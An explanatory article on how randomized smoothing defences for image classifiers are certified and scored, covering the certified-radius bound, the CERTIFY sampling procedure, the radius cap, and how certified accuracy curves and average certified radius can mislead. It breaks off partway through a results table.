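# Certified accuracy curves and average certified radius: how randomized smoothing results are scored, and how the scores mislead

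## How a smoothed classifier gets its certified radii, and how they become a score

Adversarial examples are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make an accurate classifier return the wrong label, even when a person cannot see the difference. Many defences are supported only by experiments showing that they withstand particular attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's label for a given input. Randomized smoothing is a certified defence that adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Because it treats the classifier as a black box, it works with networks of any size.

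Randomized smoothing gives each input a certified radius, the distance within which the classifier's answer cannot change. Papers summarize the radii for a test set of images by reporting the share of images that reach each of a few chosen radii (certified accuracy), the mean of all the radii (the average certified radius, ACR), or both. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that ACR has pushed the field in a bad direction and that researchers should stop using it. Judging that claim requires knowing where the radii come from, because the scores partly measure the sampling procedure rather than the network.

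### The guarantee

The starting point is an ordinary network f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g answers a query at x by asking which class f returns most often when Gaussian noise perturbs x:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input coordinate (each colour value of each pixel), and it is the same for every input. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image, so the best σ depends on the radius of interest. The base classifier also has to classify noisy images, which look very different from clean ones, so the simplest method is to train it on images with noise of the same σ added (Gaussian training).

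Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, proved the first guarantee of this kind, borrowing inequalities from a theory of how much one record can change the output of a randomised computation. Their radii were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that the field now uses. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

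R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.33 at p = 0.99, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Almost everyone replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

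The proof finds the worst possible base classifier for a fixed perturbation δ. We know only that f returns the top class with probability p_A under the noise centred at x. Among classifiers that meet this constraint, the worst is the one that returns the top class least often under the noise centred at x + δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, this classifier assigns the top class to the points that are most likely under the first noise distribution relative to the second. For two Gaussians of equal variance, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ, so the worst classifier divides space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and assigns the top class to everything on the near side. For this linear classifier, the probability of the top class at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).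 Every other f with the same p_A does at least as well.

The bound is tight in the sense that nobody can certify a larger ball knowing only p_A and p_B. A given smoothed classifier may still be robust far beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct an example on the number line, where f returns one class in a middle interval and another class on both sides of it. They choose the interval width so that the smoothed classifier returns the outer class everywhere. No perturbation changes its answer, yet the formula can certify a radius arbitrarily close to zero at the centre. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bound depends on the probability and the distance, but not on the architecture or the value of x. At a fixed σ, then, a training method can raise a certified radius only by raising p_A.

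Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A can also shrink the certified radius. If the top class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.10, with the rest scattered over other classes, the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.58σ. The one-class formula certifies no radius, because Φ⁻¹(0.45) is negative. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this loss matters most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many classes. Cohen and colleagues defend the shortcut by saying that, in their experience, the votes that miss the top class usually go to a single runner-up.

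### CERTIFY, step by step

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, works as follows for one input.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run them through the base classifier, and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Draw N fresh noisy copies and count how many of them, K, receive the guessed class. N is the sample budget, usually 100,000.
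3. From K and N, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, the failure probability, usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class together with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the class that wins the first vote has probably had some luck, and a bound computed from the same copies would be inflated by that luck. With separate samples, a wrong guess in the first step does little harm. At most one class can have a probability above one half, so a wrong guess nearly always ends in an abstention. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual image hashes, follows the same order and describes it as standard. The baseline in *RRISE* (2026), as its appendix describes it, uses a single batch for both steps. When two classes are evenly matched, this can bring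 the chance of a false certificate close to 2α. The defect is small, but a reader comparing numbers across papers would not see it.

The lower bound in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. It is the value p at which K or more agreeing copies out of N would turn up with probability exactly α. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) writes this as an equation in the binomial tail:

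α = Σ_{j=K}^{N} C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^{N−j}.

Software solves it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1.

If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an input receive the guessed class, the observed share is 0.99, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at α = 0.001 is 0.98899. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.98899) = 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145. If the true probability were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by less than two per cent. The reduction is larger with fewer copies. The same 99 per cent agreement gives a radius of 1.106 with 10,000 copies and 0.675 with 100.

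Cohen and colleagues add the noise before they standardise the colour channels, so the radius is in the units of the original image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel value by its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixel values by 8 steps each. Radii from papers that standardise first are in different units.

### The radius cap

Suppose all N copies agree. The sum in the Clopper–Pearson equation then has a single term, p^N = α, and the lower bound is α^(1/N). No input can do better than unanimity, so no certified radius can exceed

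σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

This is the radius cap. At α = 0.001 it takes these values:

| Sample budget N | Lower bound on p_A if all copies agree | Radius cap | Cap at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

The cap applies however robust the classifier is. Cohen and colleagues derive it for a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere. The true radius is infinite, but CERTIFY still reports 3.81σ. More sampling raises the cap very slowly, and a million samples would bring it to 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ needs roughly 10⁵ samples, which is somewhat loose, since their own formula gives about 218,000. Sun and colleagues give the usual figure of about 3.8σ for N = 100,000.

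Sampling budgets stay at these levels because certification is slow. On 2019 hardware, certifying one image at N = 100,000 took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and 110 seconds for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images about two months. Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth ImageNet image, 500 in all. Some recent work uses far fewer samples. *RRISE* runs its sampling baseline at budgets from 500 to 10,000, and at α = 0.001 a budget of 500 would cap every radius at 2.2σ.

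### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The certified accuracy curve plots this share against r for one classifier at one noise level, and it never rises as r grows.

Later papers tend to take this way of reporting from Cohen and colleagues, who drew one curve for each noise level. Lecuyer and colleagues had already defined certified accuracy in 2018 and plotted it against the size of the attack. They described it as a standard metric for certified defences, citing earlier work that did not involve smoothing. Cohen and colleagues contributed the tight radii from which the curve is computed. They also called their figures "approximate" certified accuracy, a qualification that is often missing from later tables.

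The qualification is there because each certificate may be wrong, with probability at most α. On 10,000 test images at α = 0.001, one should expect up to ten inputs whose radius the procedure overstates. An appendix to their paper turns the approximate figure into a proper lower bound. If a share a of m test inputs passes at radius r, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy at that radius is at least

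(1/(1 − α)) · (a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

The α inside the bracket removes the false certificates one expects on average, and the last two terms allow for an unlucky draw. Cohen and colleagues computed the correction for their 500 ImageNet images with α and ρ both at 0.001, and found that the approximate and guaranteed curves almost overlap. An approximate accuracy of 49 per cent becomes a guaranteed 48.0 per cent with 500 images, and 48.8 per cent with 10,000. They judged the difference negligible and left the correction out of their tables. Leaving it out is reasonable when the claim is that smoothing works at all on ImageNet, but harder to justify when two methods differ by one point on 500 images. The bound also holds for one radius at a time, not for the whole curve.

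Cohen and colleagues treat certified accuracy at r = 0, the left end of the curve, as the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier. Strictly, it is a little lower, because CERTIFY abstains whenever it cannot establish that p_A is above one half, and an abstention counts as a failure even if the most common class is the right one.

### The average certified radius

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second score a year later. The paper proposes a training method that puts the certified radius directly into the training objective, in place of the compute-intensive simulated attacks that earlier methods used. It evaluates the method by the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with misclassified inputs and abstentions counted as zero. Sun and colleagues, who also date the first evaluation with ACR to 2020, write it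 as the average of R(x, p_A) · 1(g(x) = y), where the second factor is 1 if the prediction matches the true label y and 0 if it does not.

Zhai and colleagues wanted a single number because certified accuracy is a function of r, which makes two models hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, for example, they compared MACER with a model that Salman and colleagues had trained on simulated attacks. MACER's certified accuracy was higher at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.5 (81, 71 and 59 per cent against 74, 67 and 57) but lower at 0.75 (43 against 47). The curves cross, so they don't rank the two models, but MACER has the higher average certified radius, at 0.556 against 0.538. The mean was a natural choice because it equals the area under the curve, but it is also close to the quantity that MACER is trained to increase.

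*MACER* states its theory with the two-class radius but computes the reported radii with the code that Cohen and colleagues released, which uses the one-class formula. ACR in published tables is therefore an average of one-class radii, each subject to the radius cap.

### Both scores on five inputs

Five invented inputs are enough to compute everything by hand. Let σ = 0.5, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

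| Input | Copies that receive the guessed class | Guess correct? | CERTIFY returns | Radius that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | yes | 1.906 | 1.906 |
| 2 | 99,000 | yes | 1.145 | 1.145 |
| 3 | 80,000 | yes | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 50,200 | yes | abstains | 0 |
| 5 | 99,900 | no | 1.500 | 0 |

Input 4 fails even though more than half of the copies went to the right class, because the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.497. Input 5 has a large, valid certified radius, but the radius guarantees only that the prediction will not change. The prediction is wrong, so the input adds nothing to either score.

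Inputs 1, 2 and 3 count at r = 0 and r = 0.25, so certified accuracy is 60 per cent at both radii. Input 3 drops out at r = 0.5, leaving 40 per cent there and at r = 1.0. Only input 1 counts at r = 1.5, for 20 per cent, and no input can count at r = 2.0, which is beyond the cap. The average certified radius is (1.906 + 1.145 + 0.414 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.693.

Input 1 supplies more than half of that total, and its radius is the cap. If the budget were 10,000 copies and the agreement rates stayed the same, the three radii would shrink to 1.599, 1.106 and 0.399, and the average would fall to 0.621. The certified accuracy at each of the radii listed earlier would not change.

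## Reading certified accuracy at fixed radii

A results table for randomized smoothing usually has a row for each training method and noise level, and a column for each of a few radii. Within a row, each entry is the share of test images for which the base classifier correctly classifies at least a required fraction of the noisy copies. Only that fraction differs between columns, even though the entries look like accuracies under increasingly strong attacks.

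### The curve is the p_A distribution on a stretched axis

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so an input reaches radius r, apart from sampling error, exactly when

p_A ≥ Φ(r/σ).

A wrong prediction counts as a failure, so p_A here has to be the probability of the correct class. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs whose correct-class probability is at least Φ(r/σ). Plotting that share against the probability threshold gives the p_A distribution, and plotting it against r gives the certified accuracy curve, so the two plots differ only in their horizontal axis. Sun and colleagues compute curves from the distribution and also show how to recover the distribution from curves published in earlier papers, without running any network again.

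These are the probabilities an input needs:

| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.691 |
| 1.0 | 0.99997 (beyond the cap) | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 1.5 | 0.999999999 (beyond the cap) | 0.9987 | 0.933 |

The required probability depends only on the ratio r/σ, which is why 0.841 appears three times. Equal steps in radius cover very unequal ranges of probability. At σ = 0.5, the first half unit of radius covers probabilities from 0.5 to 0.84, the next covers 0.84 to 0.977, and the third covers 0.977 to 0.9987. The right-hand part of a curve therefore reflects small differences in how often the base classifier is right, among inputs on which it is nearly always right.

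Sampling makes the requirement a little stricter, because CERTIFY uses a lower bound on p_A. With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, an input at σ = 0.5 needs about 84.5 per cent of its copies to agree for r = 0.5, against 84.1 per cent if p_A were known. The effect is negligible at that radius but grows near the cap. For r = 1.5, at most about 100 of the 100,000 copies can disagree, whereas a p_A exactly at the threshold would produce 135 disagreements on average. For r = 1.75, the limit is 9, against an average of 23. So the curve follows the p_A distribution closely at small and middle radii and falls below it near the cap.

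### Zeros that come from the procedure

In Cohen and colleagues' plots, each curve declines gradually and then drops abruptly to zero at the radius cap. At the usual settings, the cap is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5.

The CIFAR-10 table of Sun and colleagues has columns from r = 0 to r = 2.5 in steps of 0.25. All seven training methods have a certified accuracy of 0.0 from r = 1.00 onwards at σ = 0.25, and from r = 2.00 onwards at σ = 0.5. Those zeros make up 70 of the table's 231 accuracies, and a perfect network would also score 0.0 in those 70 places.

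A reader who does not know about the cap could mistake these zeros for a collapse in robustness. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS, a training method that applies different losses to easy and hard inputs, certifies 48.2 per cent of the images at r = 0.75 and 0.0 per cent at r = 1.00. With N = 100,000 copies per image and α = 0.001, the cap is 0.952, so the entry at r = 1.00 could rise above zero only with about 218,000 copies. Using fewer copies would create more zeros. At N = 10,000 the r = 1.75 column would be all zeros at σ = 0.5, and at N = 1,000 the 48.2 per cent would become 0.0. The failure probability α matters much less. Loosening it from 0.001 to 0.01 at N = 100,000 raises the cap at σ = 0.25 only from 0.952 to 0.978. Certifying r = 1.5 at σ = 0.25 is unrealistic because it would take about seven billion copies per image.

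Dividing r by σ makes an entry easier to interpret. At the usual settings, every model scores zero when this ratio exceeds 3.81, so only a zero at a lower ratio reflects the model's performance.

The same division reveals an error in Cohen and colleagues' paper, which set the conventions. A summary table near the front lists a certified accuracy of 19 per cent on ImageNet at r = 2.0 with σ = 0.50. That radius is 4σ, which their sample budget cannot certify for any input. The appendix gives 0.00 at that radius for σ = 0.50 and 0.19 for σ = 1.00, so the summary row should list σ = 1.00 and an ordinary accuracy of 44 per cent, not 57. The error makes the loss of ordinary accuracy that came with robustness at r = 2.0 look 13 points smaller than it was.

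### Two curves that cross

The certified accuracy curves for Gaussian training and CAT-RS at σ = 0.5 cross, so neither method has the higher accuracy at every radius. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are from Sun and colleagues, listed with the p_A required for each radius.

| Radius r | p_A needed | Gaussian training (%) | CAT-RS (%) | Gaussian lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 68.7 | 62.3 | +6.4 |
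| 0.25 | 0.691 | 57.6 | 56.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 45.7 | 50.5 | −4.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.933 | 34.0 | 44.6 | −10.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.977 | 23.7 | 38.5 | −14.8 |
| 1.25 | 0.994 | 15.9 | 32.7 | −16.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.9987 | 9.4 | 27.1 | −17.7 |
| 1.75 | 0.9998 | 4.8 | 20.6 | −15.8 |

Linear interpolation between the second and third rows puts the crossing near r = 0.29, or a p_A of about 0.72. Two papers could therefore report the same two networks correctly and rank them differently. Gaussian training would come first in a paper that printed only r = 0 and r = 0.25, while CAT-RS would come first by a wide margin in one that printed only r = 0.5 and r = 1.0.

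The second column helps explain the disagreement. The correct class wins the vote on more images with Gaussian training, but CAT-RS produces more than four times as many near-unanimous votes for the correct class. Which method is better depends on the size of the attack one wants to withstand, which can't be determined from the curve.

The choice of grid also affects how wide a range of radii each method appears to lead. Sun and colleagues find that, at every noise level they tried, Gaussian training is the best of all their methods for p_A from 0.5 to about 0.65. That range ends at a radius of about 0.10 for σ = 0.25, 0.19 for σ = 0.5 and 0.39 for σ = 1.0. With columns every 0.25, only the r = 0 column falls inside it at the two lower noise levels. The advantage there extends over small nonzero radii that the table skips, so readers may mistake it for an advantage in ordinary accuracy alone.

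Some pairs of curves don't cross. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS and Gaussian training both have 43.6 per cent certified accuracy at r = 0, and CAT-RS is ahead at every larger radius reported, by 0.4 points at r = 0.5 and by 8.0 points at r = 3.5. Whether 0.4 points is a real lead depends on the number of test images, discussed below.

### Earlier arguments for the whole curve

Researchers who measure robustness with attacks instead of proofs have the same problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) pointed out that any figure for robustness depends on two somewhat arbitrary choices, the perturbation size and the norm that measures it. To remove the first choice, they proposed a robustness curve, which gives, for each size ε, the share of inputs for which some perturbation no larger than ε leads to an error. Certified accuracy gives a cautious estimate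 of this share because, apart from false certificates, the share of inputs that fail to certify at r is an upper limit on the share that an attacker within that distance could turn into errors.

The shape of the curve can also depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues show that the curves for different norms are stretched copies of one another for a linear classifier, but can differ in shape when the boundary is curved. In one of their examples, every data point lies at L2 distance 1 from the boundary, so the L2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at that distance, while the L1 and L∞ curves climb in steps. (L1 adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates, and L∞ is the largest of them.) A certified accuracy curve from Gaussian smoothing therefore describes robustness in L2. Dividing an L2 radius by the square root of the number of coordinates gives an L∞ guarantee, but the resulting radius is small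 for images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so r = 0.5 protects against changing all of them at once by up to about 2.3 steps out of 255.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, checked whether the curves of real networks cross. They attacked publicly released CIFAR-10 classifiers with L∞ limits of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, all within the range that papers commonly use. Of the four robustly trained networks, the one trained on simulated attacks had the lowest error at the smallest limit (38 per cent), the third lowest at the middle one (68 per cent) and the highest at the largest (92 per cent). A network trained with a provable bound in its loss rose from third place at the smallest limit to first at the largest.

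They also proved that adding more columns cannot rule out such reversals in general. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier has lower error at every size in one set and higher error at every size in the other. The construction needs only points on a line and two decision thresholds. Both classifiers label all the points correctly, and the distances from the points to the thresholds make the two error curves jump alternately as the perturbation size grows.

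A certified accuracy curve never rises, so the printed entries limit its values at the radii in between. Between r = 0.75 and r = 1.0, Gaussian training in the table above certifies at most 34.0 per cent and CAT-RS at least 38.5 per cent, so CAT-RS must be ahead throughout that interval. The same reasoning works for each later interval up to r = 1.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the entries narrowly fail to show that CAT-RS is ahead, because Gaussian training could be as high as 45.7 per cent and CAT-RS as low as 44.6. The theorem therefore describes a worst case, and when the grid is fine and the gap between the methods is large, the ranking has little room to change between entries.

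Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, Risse and colleagues counted 12 that reported a single perturbation size and only 5 that examined the full range. Three of those 5 analyzed randomized smoothing. An attack-based curve requires a computationally intensive search for the smallest successful perturbation of every image, whereas CERTIFY returns a radius for each image, so the run that fills the table also provides the data for the complete curve.

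Current benchmarks elsewhere still rank models at a single perturbation size, although guidelines have long recommended the complete curve, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers*. When they varied the size, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking under L2. Their proposals include a new index that also reduces each curve to one number, based on area.

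Risse and colleagues acknowledge that when curves cross, a reader still needs some sense of which radii matter. They suggest comparing the radii with the distance between images of different classes. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest such pair is 3.61 apart in L2. No classifier can be right on both images of that pair with radii above 1.8, because the two balls would overlap. Below 1.8, no two of these images conflict in this way, so failures there are due to the classifier or the certificate. Every column in which σ = 0.5 can have a non-zero entry falls in this range. The distance between classes does not indicate how large a perturbation an attacker would use or how large a change a person would notice.

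### The constant-classifier line

A certified accuracy of 9.4 per cent at r = 1.5 on CIFAR-10 is lower than that of a classifier that returns "airplane" for every input. With this constant classifier, CERTIFY gives every image a radius equal to the cap. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so the classifier is right on 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, and its certified accuracy curve is a horizontal line at 10 per cent from r = 0 to the cap.

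At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training falls below the 10 per cent line at r = 1.5 (9.4 per cent) and r = 1.75 (4.8 per cent). At σ = 1.0, it is below the line in the last four columns, from r = 1.75 onwards, with 9.2, 6.0, 3.8 and 2.3 per cent. The other six methods that Sun and colleagues compare stay above 10 per cent in every column short of the cap, some narrowly. The lowest of these scores is 11.6 per cent, at σ = 1.0 and r = 2.5, for a method that penalises inconsistent predictions across noisy copies of an input. That is about five times the figure for Gaussian training, but only 1.6 points more than a classifier that ignores its input would score.

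Cohen and colleagues came close to including this baseline. The caption of their CIFAR-10 table notes that random guessing would attain an accuracy of 0.1, and the table has an entry of 0.08 at σ = 0.50 and r = 1.5. For a certificate, though, the right comparison is the constant classifier, which also has an accuracy of 10 per cent and keeps it at every radius up to the cap. A base classifier that guessed at random on each noisy copy would give every class about a tenth of the votes, so CERTIFY would abstain on nearly every image.

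A network below the line can still have value. The Gaussian-trained one classifies 68.7 per cent of the images correctly at r = 0, and the images it certifies at r = 1.5 may come from several classes. But its accuracy at r = 1.5 is not evidence of useful robustness at that radius, since a classifier that has learned nothing does better there.

With unequal classes, the constant-classifier baseline equals the largest class's share of the data. In their proof about constant classifiers, Sun and colleagues use the fact that this share is at least 1/K with K classes. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes of equal size, the baseline is 0.1 per cent and hardly matters. In a medical screening set where 85 per cent of the images show healthy tissue, a constant classifier would certify 85 per cent at every radius up to the cap. A smoothed classifier that certified 80 per cent at one of those radii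 would do worse, but would look impressive in a table without the baseline.

### How many images stand behind a percentage

Cohen and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images, and Sun and colleagues appear to have used the same number of ImageNet images. With 500 images, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 points. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet table, 66 of the 74 non-zero accuracies are multiples of 0.2, whereas only about half would be if any percentage with one decimal place were possible. The other eight, such as 66.7, cannot be accuracies on 500 images, so they must come from somewhere else or contain rounding errors.

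If we treat the subset as a random draw, the usual 95 per cent interval for a certified accuracy a measured on m images is a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/m). With 500 images, the margin is ±4.4 points at an accuracy of 50 per cent, ±3.5 points at 20 per cent and ±2.6 points at 10 per cent. With the full CIFAR-10 test set, it is ±1.0 point at 50 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues' correction for false certificates does not cover this error. It treats the set of images as fixed, so it does not account for how those 500 were chosen from the 50,000, which is the larger source of uncertainty here.

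Intervals of ±4.4 points would make most ImageNet comparisons inconclusive if each method were tested on its own random images. When the methods share the same images, a paired comparison is more precise. Let b be the number of images that only method A certifies at radius r, and c the number that only method B certifies. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/m, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/m. Images that both methods certify, or that neither does, cancel out, which removes the effect of having drawn an easy or a hard subset.

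On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and r = 1.0, the method that penalises inconsistency certifies 44.0 per cent of images (220) and Gaussian training certifies 37.2 per cent (186). If the two methods were tested on independent samples, the difference would be 6.8 ± 6.1 points, which barely excludes zero. If they were tested on the same images, and 49 were certified only by the first method and 15 only by Gaussian training, the difference would be 6.8 ± 3.1 points. This split is hypothetical, because computing the real one requires each image's radius under each method, not just the accuracies.

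Even without those radii, we can tell that some differences are too small to be statistically significant. If two methods were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all disagreements favour the same method would be 6 per cent for five disagreements and 3 per cent for six. On 500 images, a lead of fewer than six images, or 1.2 points, therefore cannot pass the customary 5 per cent test. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the best two methods in the ImageNet table have 50.2 and 50.0 per cent, a difference of one image. The 0.4-point lead of CAT-RS over Gaussian training at σ = 1.0 is two images.

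All the certified accuracies in a table row come from the same images and the same estimates of p_A. A few images with high p_A under one method can therefore raise its accuracy at many radii at once, so leads at several radii are not independent evidence that the method is better.

On CIFAR-10, the 0.8-point lead of Gaussian training over CAT-RS at r = 0.25 is about 80 images out of 10,000. Under the paired formula, it is distinguishable from zero only if the two networks disagree on fewer than about 1,670 images. Results also vary between training runs, which a comparison of a single pair of networks can't measure. Sun and colleagues trained their method three times with different random seeds. At σ = 0.5 the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.26 points, depending on the radius, and at σ = 1.0 it reached 0.44. If Gaussian training and CAT-RS vary by similar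 amounts, a 0.8-point gap between single runs is suggestive at most and doesn't settle which method is better at r = 0.25. From r = 0.75 to r = 1.75, CAT-RS leads by more than ten points, which is too much for either source of error to reverse.

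## Choosing the noise level for each radius

With σ = 0.25, CAT-RS certifies 48.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.75 and none at r = 2.0. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 34.3 per cent at r = 0.75 and 19.3 per cent at r = 2.0. No noise level is best at every radius, so researchers have to choose which σ to use for each certified accuracy they report. This choice can change the reported accuracy by more than switching training methods does.

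### How noise trades against accuracy

Cohen and colleagues show that the noise level does not affect the certified radius if the base classifier is linear with two classes. For an input at distance d from the boundary, p_A is Φ(d/σ), so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals d for any σ. With a neural network, the radius can change with σ. Doubling σ enlarges an input's radius only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by less than half. For example, an input with p_A = 0.977 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.5, and at σ = 0.5 it needs a p_A above 0.841 for a larger radius.

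Sampling is another reason to prefer more noise, because it caps the certified radius at a value proportional to σ. Even in the linear case, an input 1.5 from the boundary gets a certified radius of only 0.95 at σ = 0.25, but about 1.46 at σ = 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for Gaussian training show how these effects add up over a test set. The entries are certified accuracies in per cent.

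| Radius r | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 77 | 66 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 61 | 55 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 42 | 43 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 25 | 32 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 lowers ordinary accuracy by 36 percentage points. But the high-noise classifier certifies 14 per cent of the images at a radius more than three times the largest possible with σ = 0.12.

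In the table, each network's certified accuracy falls to about that of the network trained with about twice the noise when r reaches about 2σ, where σ is the smaller noise level: 60 against 61 per cent at r = 0.25, 42 against 43 at r = 0.5, and 22 against 22 at r = 1.0. These radii are well below the cap set by the sampling procedure, so for Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 the larger noise gives higher certified accuracy before the cap forces the switch.

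The crossover comes later in other cases. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.50 classifier still leads their σ = 1.00 classifier at r = 1.5, by 29 per cent to 26, before its certified accuracy drops to zero at its cap of 1.91. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' results for CAT-RS on CIFAR-10, the σ = 0.25 network, whose cap is 0.95, leads the σ = 0.5 network at r = 0.75 by 48.2 per cent to 44.6. The best σ at that radius depends partly on the sample budget, since 1,000 noisy copies per image would be too few to certify r = 0.75 at σ = 0.25.

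A σ that works well for one dataset may not work well for another with images of a different size. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. For example, shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces noise with σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.125, because independent errors partly cancel in an average.

### Three ways to report the results

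The most complete way to report results is to give one curve for each σ, as Cohen and colleagues do in their figures and appendix tables. A reader can then see each classifier's certified accuracy at every radius, but to compare training methods, they have to compare a whole set of curves for each one.

Another way is to fix one σ in advance and report only its curve. Cohen and colleagues do this on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 when they compare their bound with earlier ones and when they vary the sample budget or the failure probability. A fixed σ works well for these comparisons because they aren't about the noise level. It is less suitable for ranking training methods, since the ranking may hold only at that σ.

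The remaining option is best-over-σ accuracy, the highest certified accuracy at each radius among all the noise levels tried. Cohen and colleagues open their paper with a table of these accuracies for ImageNet, and its row for r = 2.0 contains the misprint described earlier. Sun and colleagues confirm the correction with their results for Gaussian training, which are 0.0 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 19.4 per cent at σ = 1.0. They used other researchers' released networks where they could, and their figures match Cohen and colleagues' to within rounding, so they probably measured the same network again rather than replicating the result independently. The corrected table follows.

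| Radius r | Best σ | Certified accuracy at r (%) | Ordinary accuracy of that classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19 | 44 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

The last column shows that the table covers at least three classifiers and that certifying anything at r = 2.0 lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 points. Without that column, a reader could mistake 49, 37, 19 and 12 per cent for the declining curve of a single classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67 per cent.

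The column still leaves out what happens at the radii in between. At r = 0.5, the classifier with σ = 0.50 certifies 46 per cent, only 3 points less than the classifier with σ = 0.25, which is the best in the first row. At r = 1.0, the σ = 0.50 classifier certifies 37 per cent and the σ = 0.25 classifier certifies nothing. Most people choosing a classifier would give up those 3 points, but σ = 0.25 is listed in the first row because each row compares the classifiers at only one radius.

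### What a best-over-σ row hides

Later tables often leave out ordinary accuracy and even σ. This loss of information is easy to measure for CAT-RS on CIFAR-10, because Sun and colleagues give its full results at three noise levels.

| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Best over σ | Ordinary accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3 | 62.3 | 43.2 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 58.8 | 76.3 |
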